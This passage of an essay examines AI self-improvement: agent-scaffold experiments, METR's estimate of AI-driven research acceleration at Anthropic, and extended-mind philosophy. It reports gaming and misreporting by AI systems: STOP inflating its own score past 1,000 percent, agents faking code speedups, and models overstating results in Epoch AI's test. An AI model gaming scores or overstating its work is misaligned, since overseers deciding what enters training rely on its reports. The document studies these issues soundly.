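| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Both models, grading, budget, and the outer agent during each run | About 0.78, whichever agent was in charge |
| SEAL | The weights, through training material | Training algorithm, questions, rewards | Diminishing returns after two rounds |

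In every case people kept control of the scoring. STOP's accuracy of over 1,000 percent shows why: a system that can change its own score may be able to raise it more easily that way than by doing better work. Hiding part of the test seems to help. AIDE² judged its agents on data they couldn't see, and they also became less likely to cheat on a separate task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips, that had played no part in the selection. With the original agent, 21 of 38 apparent speedups mostly vanished or caused a crash in real use, compared with 12 for the final agent.

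But a fixed test also limits how much a system can improve. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything its test can measure. Researchers there and at two companies have proposed a method to overcome this limit.

Many systems beyond these five have the same problem. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement worked best where something reliable, such as a formal proof checker, could verify the results, and worst where a model had to judge itself. Open-ended self-improvement was still limited on every measure they examined. Someone also has to decide what is worth testing, which a better proof checker can't do. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) likewise found that existing agents mostly follow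 fixed learning loops designed by people. They argue that an agent would have to plan and evaluate its own learning to keep improving across different kinds of tasks.

### Closer to a method than to a mind

The hyperagents pass the test for recursion that the self-compiling compiler failed. On a new problem, with the same model, the modified meta agents found improvements that the original missed. So editing a scaffold can improve the optimizer, and at least some of these systems are more than better tools.

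But the agents learned to keep records, compare results and try another approach when they got stuck. In Yudkowsky's five levels, this is metaknowledge, the level that people improved by inventing science. An AI that improves its scaffold does something similar, but much faster, and it can copy the result exactly.

This also helps explain why the gains leveled off. A carpenter who starts keeping good notes will stop repeating his mistakes, which may help him a lot at first but less over time, as he becomes limited by how well he thinks. STOP's failure with weaker models suggests that an AI's weights limit it in the same way, although nobody has yet separated that limit from the limits of the tests.

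The process would accelerate only if each improved agent achieved more than the one before with the same effort. One such step helped in the experiments with hyperagents, while the ignition test ended in a tie. Testing a longer chain of steps would require many more runs, because chance affects both what an agent proposes and how well the proposal scores. Srikanth and colleagues considered even a decisive version of their test too expensive.

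## What AI companies' own use of AI in research shows

AI companies run a longer chain of such steps as part of their normal work. Each model helps build the next, and the weights change as well as the scaffold. But the companies have no control group and publish only part of what they measure. The fullest public record is about Anthropic, which released figures on its own work in 2026 and let outside evaluators look at its internal data.

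### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next Claude better at mathematics. She describes an experiment to the current Claude, which writes the code, trains a few small models and reports the results. She and her colleagues decide whether to trust the results and whether to use the new mix in the next large training run. That run takes weeks or months and produces the new Claude's weights. The staff then start on the next idea with the new Claude.

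| Step | Who does most of it | What it does to the next model's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | People | Sets the direction for everything after it |
| Writing and running the experiment | Claude | Nothing yet |
| Deciding which results to trust and use | People | Determines which changes get into training |
| The large training run | The training algorithm | Fixes the new weights |
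| Starting the next experiment | People with the new Claude | Begins another turn |

Claude's work affects the next model's thinking only if it changes what that model learns during training, or how it learns. Much of the work changes neither. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. The fix made the next model arrive sooner but did not change the model itself.

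So the cycle of improvement in AI research includes the mind of an AI, which was never true of Intel's chips. People are also involved at two points in each cycle.

### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

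Neither figure separates code that helps build the next model from code that keeps a website running. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's interface for outside programmers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes helped customers a lot but did not improve the next Claude's judgment.

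In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic gets cleaner numbers from a fixed test. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the same training run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting program contains, so it doesn't carry over to real training, where AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1 percent. The results do show that successive models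 became much better at one part of AI research, though Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success.

Anthropic has also tried to test models' judgment. It took 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's choice above the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models are improving at choosing the direction of research, but they are still far from replacing the person who does it.

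### From lines of code to finished research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), worked out what it could mean using a standard economic formula. Leaving out any help AI gives with other work, it is

*U* = *M*^*β*

*U* is how many times as much research a person gets done, *M* is how many times as much code they produce, and *β* is the share of working time spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8.

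The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If it can't, each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then do at most twice as much other work, even if coding took no time, and so would need at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code as before, so either code can replace some of the other work or they are producing a good deal of code they don't need.

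Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. People at METR, for instance, have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI may also write more lines of code for the same job. If it writes 1.8 times as many, the estimate falls to around 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with some of the assumptions.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their projects. They could use AI only on a randomly selected set of tasks. AI made them about 20 percent slower, although they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

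That trial is too old to show how much AI helps programmers now. METR later found that it couldn't run another randomized trial of the same kind because developers were so unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful, though people can also be reluctant to give up something that is merely pleasant. People METR surveyed put their own speedup at around twofold. The 2025 trial is still a reason to be cautious about such self-reports. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their gains by as much as the developers in that trial did, a reported fourfold gain would be a little under threefold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, or whether it has changed direction. In May 2026, METR (2026) gave an earlier Anthropic staff survey little weight because of its reliance on self-reports, its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

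### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked more directly at whether the models themselves were improving faster. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal data on training methods, training compute, hiring and the test scores of unreleased models. The team did not try those models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

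Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves, which makes an outside estimate valuable even when its range is this wide.

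The part that METR could publish is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the index is logarithmic, growth that was already exponential had become faster.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models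 may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that these models rule out an explanation that public releases alone would allow, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which shows that even forecasters who believe in fast progress can underestimate it.

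### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of that doubling, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

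In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Readers can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR had the right to report when Anthropic did so. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and a company whose methods really were working would be expected to redact such information. But by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had more than one reasonable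 interpretation, so even a reader who trusts METR completely is relying on its judgment about how to interpret that evidence.

A rival explanation uses only public data. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may have been getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

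This explanation fits the timing well, and it fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR also thinks other causes were important in late 2025, but it has a different explanation for why the fast pace has lasted. A single new method should bring smaller gains as researchers use up its easy improvements, so the case for AI assistance gets stronger if Anthropic's pace holds or rises through 2027. However, OpenAI's speedup lasted well over a year without help from capable agents, so one more year at the same pace would be weak evidence.

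The speedup matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speedup was real but had not reached a factor of 2. In the private version of the same document, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

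### AI in the researcher's place

METR measured what people and AI achieve together. Other tests left the research to the AI, and most of the results were poor.

Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether AI can invent one.

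The comparison is demanding because Epoch picked a method that had worked, and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not have found it either. Still, the self-improvement loop depends on somebody finding such methods. The overstated write-ups are also a problem, because the people who decide what goes into a training run rely on such reports.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample. The researchers may also have favored their own approach, though they were the people best placed to notice a bad answer.

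Anthropic reports that in April 2026 it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent with about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times as many hours as the people worked. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where it would have to work to affect the next Claude.

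AI's strength on tasks where a computer can check the answer explains Kirgis's results but not Epoch's, since a training method also gets a score. Epoch's task seems to have required an idea that trying variations would not easily produce. In STOP and AIDE², agents had improved code against a fixed score, but a new training method differs more from what the agent starts with than a better prompt or search loop does.

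Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart, that progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. On that view, AI could speed up most of the work without ever having a great idea. The history of algorithms gives this only partial support, because two changes supplied most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured up to 2023. If gains are that concentrated, automating the rest of the work helps less than its share of research hours suggests. But reinforcement learning and better data have contributed a lot since then, and those gains may depend more on many small steps.

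### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws the largest conclusion from it. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The argument is that progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and compute is growing no faster than before. If each used to supply half of progress, and progress has since doubled, algorithms must now supply three times as much as they did (½ + ½ has become ½ + 1½). Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

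Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and the compute for experiments hasn't grown faster either. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives a factor of four to nine. (Kwa cites slightly different weights from Greenblatt, which give 3.5 to 7.4.) Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months researchers need more help to keep up the pace. Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold increase in labor.

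Each step is sound if its inputs are, but the inputs are so uncertain that Cotra calls the result very uncertain too. Her estimate matches an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about twelvefold in October. But the staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system, and METR treated the answer as very loose evidence. The match adds little support because both figures are rough, especially since the 2025 trial showed how easily people misjudge their own speed.

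Cotra describes a tenfold speedup as putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The tests by Epoch and Kirgis suggest a less even speedup, in which typing, testing and debugging take almost no time but thinking takes as long as before. The overall speedup can still be tenfold, but only if thinking was less than a tenth of the original work, assuming more experiments can't make up for it. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, which is compatible with a tenfold speedup. The next large speedup would then have to come from direction-setting, the part of the work that AI does worst.

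More capable models could speed up the researchers further, which would bring still more capable models. If this compounds, Cotra writes, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple illustration, which is not Cotra's model, shows how. In the past year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Suppose the pace doubles after each such two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth would take six months, the one after that three, and the whole infinite series would add up to twelve months.

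This is the 36-month calculation with new numbers, and the time a training run takes limits it in the same way. The pace has also doubled only once. In the growth models, whether it doubles again depends on whether *a* · *r* is above 1, and a single doubling doesn't show whether it is.

The new evidence has nevertheless led some professional forecasters to expect faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that a speedup of 1.7 from AI is five months ahead of AI 2027, their own scenario of very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given even odds that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down.

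### What the skeptics can still say

Naam's argument about Intel applies quite directly to Anthropic, though his essay came out in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. More complicated chips used up Intel's extra computing power, and some of the extra code at Anthropic has gone into tools and cleanup that nobody would have bothered with before.

The comparison with Intel now counts against Naam in one respect. Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, while Anthropic's rate of progress increased, if METR is right. But that rate only roughly doubled, at one company, over one year. A better tool could produce one such increase, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep producing them, faster each time, and so far only one has been measurable.

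Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept more than Naam does. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

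METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it isn't evidence against the chasm they describe. A company could double its progress on such tasks for years and still need people to decide what is worth doing. Anthropic's sessions data are evidence against the chasm, since Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from 26 to 76 percent in six months. However, a Claude model judged whether the work succeeded, and a person had still chosen each problem.

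Anthropic already provides an example of their point about organizations. As Claude wrote more code, review became the new bottleneck because people could no longer keep up. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has a Claude read every proposed change before it goes in. When the company tested this on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website and missed the rest. Automated review relieves the bottleneck by taking people out of one more step, which makes the loop more closed.

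Skeptics would expect the next bottleneck to be harder to remove. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such a bottleneck and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders, including Naam, cannot see which ones METR considered.

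## Can a tool be told apart from the mind that uses it?

A carpenter's saw is clearly a tool and his judgment is clearly part of his mind, but many things that improve research lie somewhere in between. Two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether Claude is a tool the researchers use or part of the mind that does the research.

Six examples cover most of that range: a notebook, a notation that someone has learned, the scaffold around an AI model, a database that the scaffold searches for relevant text, a change to the model's weights, and a newly trained successor. There are at least five ways to decide which of them belong to the mind:

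- Location: is the item inside the system that does the thinking?
- Dependence: does the gain vanish when someone takes the item away?
- Role: does it choose what to do, or only serve whatever does the choosing?
- Reach: does changing it affect how the system finds every later improvement?
- Modifiability: can the system change it at all?

### Inside or outside the skull

The simplest rule puts the mind inside the skull and tools outside it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue against this rule. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast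 as the button does. They think the implant would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently when it does the same job.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

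"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote each entry because he had accepted it at the time. The less a resource is like this, the less clearly it counts as part of someone's mind, and some cases may have no definite answer.

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that the rapid growth of human intellect in recent evolutionary time may owe as much to language, which let people use the world around them to think, as to changes in the brain. This gives some support to Chollet's view that most human intelligence lies outside the brain.

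Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that two things can work closely together without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but isn't part of it. They parody the opposing view by asking why a pencil would think that two and two make four, and having Clark answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They want a theory of what makes a process a case of thinking, though they admit that psychology has no settled one. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook depend on convention for their meaning, unlike the states of Inga's brain.

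The logical point is correct, since frequent use alone doesn't make a pencil part of a mind. The joke is less fair, because a single neuron can't add either, but neurons are still part of what does the adding. The proposal about meaning is also little help with AI, because knowing whether a language model's states have meaning of their own would not tell us how fast AI will improve.

Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, illustrate the distinction with a car. The motor is part of what makes it a car, while the fuel only lets it run. They treat a calculator as an aid when it speeds up sums people can already do, but as part of the mind when it lets them do something new, such as finding the logarithm of a large number. They add that the distinction matters in philosophy but makes very little difference to cognitive science. It also makes little difference to growth, since a car needs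 both a motor and fuel to move.

In an AI system, the boundary between mind and tool is often just a choice that engineers make. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* describes a classification of AI agents' actions in which searching a memory database is internal, while using a website or controlling a robot is external. Other researchers call the same kind of database external memory, but the label doesn't affect how well an agent works.

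### Taking the item away

Dependence seems a more promising criterion, because we can test it by taking the thing away. Students who had practiced with a chatbot did worse once they lost it, so by this test the chatbot was a tool. Written numerals also help mostly while the page is there, but a child who has learned the mental abacus can use it without any physical aid.

Being removable does not distinguish a tool from a mind, because a mind can lose its parts too. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing part of the brain also makes a person less capable. Similarly, restoring an AI's old weights removes whatever the new weights had added. Constant availability does not clearly distinguish them either. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as much as on his memory, which fails him when he is asleep or drunk. An agent's scaffold is likewise available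 whenever the agent runs.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examined dependence in a real system, which they named Digital Andy. (Andy Clark is the Clark of the Otto's notebook example.) They put 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into a database and connected it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When someone asks a question, an app retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning.

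When asked who Otto was, the model without the database explained that Otto is a Germanic name. With the database, it described the man with the notebook. It also described him without the database when the prompt told it to answer as Andy Clark, so it had probably learned about Clark's work in training. The model did need the database to answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, and the app had to search the database by paragraph instead of by longer section.

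The same database was therefore essential for one question and nearly redundant for another. Smart and colleagues argue that redundancy doesn't settle whether something is part of a mind. Someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper is using the paper, even if they could have managed without it. In their view, what matters is whether the system really uses what it retrieves.

### Choosing and serving

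Otto decides when to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model doesn't decide when to consult the database, because the app searches it before the model gets the question. The app also receives the question and displays the answer, so one could equally call the model a part of the app. The paper therefore concludes that the database does not extend the model's mind, although a footnote attributes that view to Paul Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three authors don't all agree. Many newer models decide when to search or use a tool, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

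For self-improvement, the role something plays matters more than where it is or whether the mind depends on it, because whatever does the choosing determines which improvements the system finds. A saw has no part in choosing which saw is made next, but in some systems the choosing is shared. In STOP, the program that rewrote its own search procedure, the model suggested changes and the scaffold determined which ones to develop further. At Anthropic, people mostly choose the direction of the research, and Claude makes many of the smaller decisions.

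Generative AI can also affect what its users want to do. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses this with examples from drawing and writing. A writer might start a sentence without knowing how to end it, then accept the ending a chatbot suggests. The writer makes the final decision, but has considered only the option the chatbot supplied.

Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, offer a stricter test. They deny that the main argument for extended minds rests on a fallacy, but they think a close connection is not enough. The connected system must, as a whole, do something meaningful and take responsibility for it. If the museum turns out not to be on 53rd Street, for example, Otto has to correct his notebook because it can't correct itself. In AI research, people still do much of this correcting. When models overstated their results in Epoch AI's test, their readers had to find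 the mistake.

### How far a change reaches

Better judgment differs from a better saw largely in its reach, the range of tasks it helps with. Yudkowsky's five levels are mainly a ranking by reach. Reach also corresponds roughly to *a* in the growth models, which is the weight of the improving technology in research.

How far a change reaches depends on what it does, not on the kind of thing that changed. A notebook full of addresses has almost no effect on how its owner invents things. The logs that hyperagents learned to keep about their failed versions helped them find improvements on a problem they had never seen. In SEAL, a model changed its own weights to remember facts from a passage, and those facts would do little for its next improvement. So a log entry can reach further than a weight change that stores facts, and a weight change that improves reasoning, as reinforcement learning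 did, can reach further than either.

In an online discussion of human evolution, one participant argued that the start of cumulative culture differed in kind from every later invention, because it let each new mind learn from all the earlier ones. Another replied that a larger working memory or a good mathematical idea also helps with many later discoveries, and saw no real distinction. Culture surely helped with more discoveries than any single mathematical idea, but neither participant could say how widely a change has to help before it counts as a new kind of process.

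### What the system can change

People can rewrite a notebook in minutes and change a notation over generations, but they can't redesign the way their neurons learn. For people, this is the clearest of the five lines between tool and mind. It also explains why one reader in 2008 thought the line might disappear for AI. People can copy knowledge from one another but not the ability to think, whereas developers can copy both from one computer to another.

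Another reader, Drucker, doubted that an AI could replace parts of its own mind, because everything in a complicated mind depends on everything else. Yudkowsky answered that programmers often build software from replaceable parts, and that an AI that understood its own design would not have to change it at random. Yudkowsky's answer describes scaffolds well. Today's weights are closer to what Drucker described, since nobody knows which weights to edit to make an AI a better researcher. An AI can change its weights only indirectly, through training.

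A reader named Ian asked Yudkowsky about a person who modifies the genes that build the brain, which could improve the mind itself rather than its tools. Yudkowsky replied that progress would be slow, because we know so little about how genes affect brains and because children take 18 years to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have an enormous effect on society, but it would not be the feedback loop he was talking about. Another reader, Ben, suggested that even a gain of 5 percent per generation would compound. It would, but each doubling would take about 14 generations, or more than 250 years.

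Parents who redesigned their children's brains would be changing the designer, like the carpenter who trains a better apprentice. If that still isn't the process Yudkowsky had in mind, then being able to modify the designer isn't enough to define it. The size of each gain and the length of each cycle also count, and both vary by degree.

### Five criteria, six cases

The table applies each criterion to each example. "The system" is a person in the first two rows and an AI agent in the others.

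| Item | Location | Does the gain vanish without it? | Does it do the choosing? | Reach | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Outside the skull | Yes | No | Usually small, larger if it records what worked | Yes |
| Learned notation | On the page and in the head | Partly | No, but it makes some steps easier to think of | Wide within its subject | Yes, slowly |
| Scaffold | Outside the weights, inside the agent | Yes | Partly | Wide if it includes the step that proposes changes | Yes, if people allow it |
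| Retrieval database | Engineers disagree | Yes, unless the weights hold the same facts | No | Usually small | Yes |
| Change to the weights | Inside | Yes, if someone restores the old weights | Yes, if it affects judgment | Anything from one fact to all later work | Only through training, which people mostly control |
| New successor | A separate system | Yes, but it survives the loss of the old model | Yes, once it takes over the work | Wide if it does research | Partly, by helping to design it |

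The columns differ, so there are several lines between tools and minds. Location and dependence are poor guides to growth. Role and reach are better, but both come in degrees. Modifiability separates tool from mind fairly sharply in people, but the line is blurred in AI.

The AI that people fear or hope for would do much of the choosing, affect most later improvements, and itself be open to change. The human brain has the first two properties but is very hard to change. Notebooks are easy to change but do none of the choosing. Writing and science came closer, since they changed how people search for improvements, but a person with the same kind of brain still had to use them. An AI successor could have all three properties. A self-editing scaffold already has them to some extent, although its model limits what it can achieve.

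### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what counts as new

Hanson had asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as "recursive", and he would not have been surprised that the line between tool and mind can be drawn in several places. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about the five levels, he wrote that one can describe a new thing as completely unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions one emphasizes. Some earlier kinds of growth had also opened up further ways to grow. Hanson thought the main issue was how similar those cases were to an AI that changes its own architecture, and therefore which abstractions were most useful.

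Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too general to include the new feedback loop can't be used to show that the loop makes no difference. He said that extending past trends to a self-improving AI was like studying how a bird flies and then predicting its flight outside the atmosphere. In the essay itself, he had argued more modestly that people have to accept that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are different things before they can argue about whether they have similar effects.

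The modest demand is reasonable, and the table meets it, since farming fed more minds, while an AI's successor can be a different kind of mind. But every important invention differs from earlier ones in some way, so a difference is only a reason to look for different behavior. Hanson looked at the economic record and found that the arrival of farming sped up growth more than Yudkowsky's ranking would suggest.

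Classifying self-improvement as a new or familiar kind of process does not settle whether it can sustain itself. The layer that made the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor self-sustaining was no different in kind from the layer before it. The self-improving compiler stalled even though it had a new kind of feedback loop.

### Who is the "self"?

The word "self" again raises the question of where the self is located. In 2008 Tim Tyler argued that people and their machines should count as single entities, and that anyone who looked only at the neurons would miss where all the change was happening. Another reader found it more natural to say that an AI designs its successor, using itself as the template, than that it modifies itself, because each version is in many ways a new entity. On this view, there may be no single self that lasts from one version to the next.

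Salvaggio asks what supplies the signal that shows whether a system has improved. Something also has to change that signal when it stops being useful. If people do this, they are part of the system that improves itself. Salvaggio argues that current models can't judge every part of their own design equally well, and compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. Agents that are all copies of one model would need varied outside input to avoid this.

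The comparison is too pessimistic for tasks with a clear winner or score, as AlphaGo Zero showed. For other tasks, Salvaggio's concern is reasonable. Kirgis's agents kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed, and the human researchers had to tell them so afterwards.

Whether something improves itself also depends on where we draw the boundary around the self. If the self is Claude's weights, Claude doesn't improve itself, because Anthropic's staff and training algorithm change the weights. If the self is the whole company, Anthropic does improve itself, as Intel did.

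The same parts change wherever we draw the boundary. Intel's chips and software changed with every generation, while the engineers who chose the designs kept the same kind of brain. Anthropic's researchers keep theirs too, but Claude, which changes with every generation, now makes some of the choices. We can therefore compare the two companies without deciding what the "self" is, by asking what share of the choices the changing parts make. They made almost none at Intel and make some at Anthropic, where people still decide what counts as an improvement.
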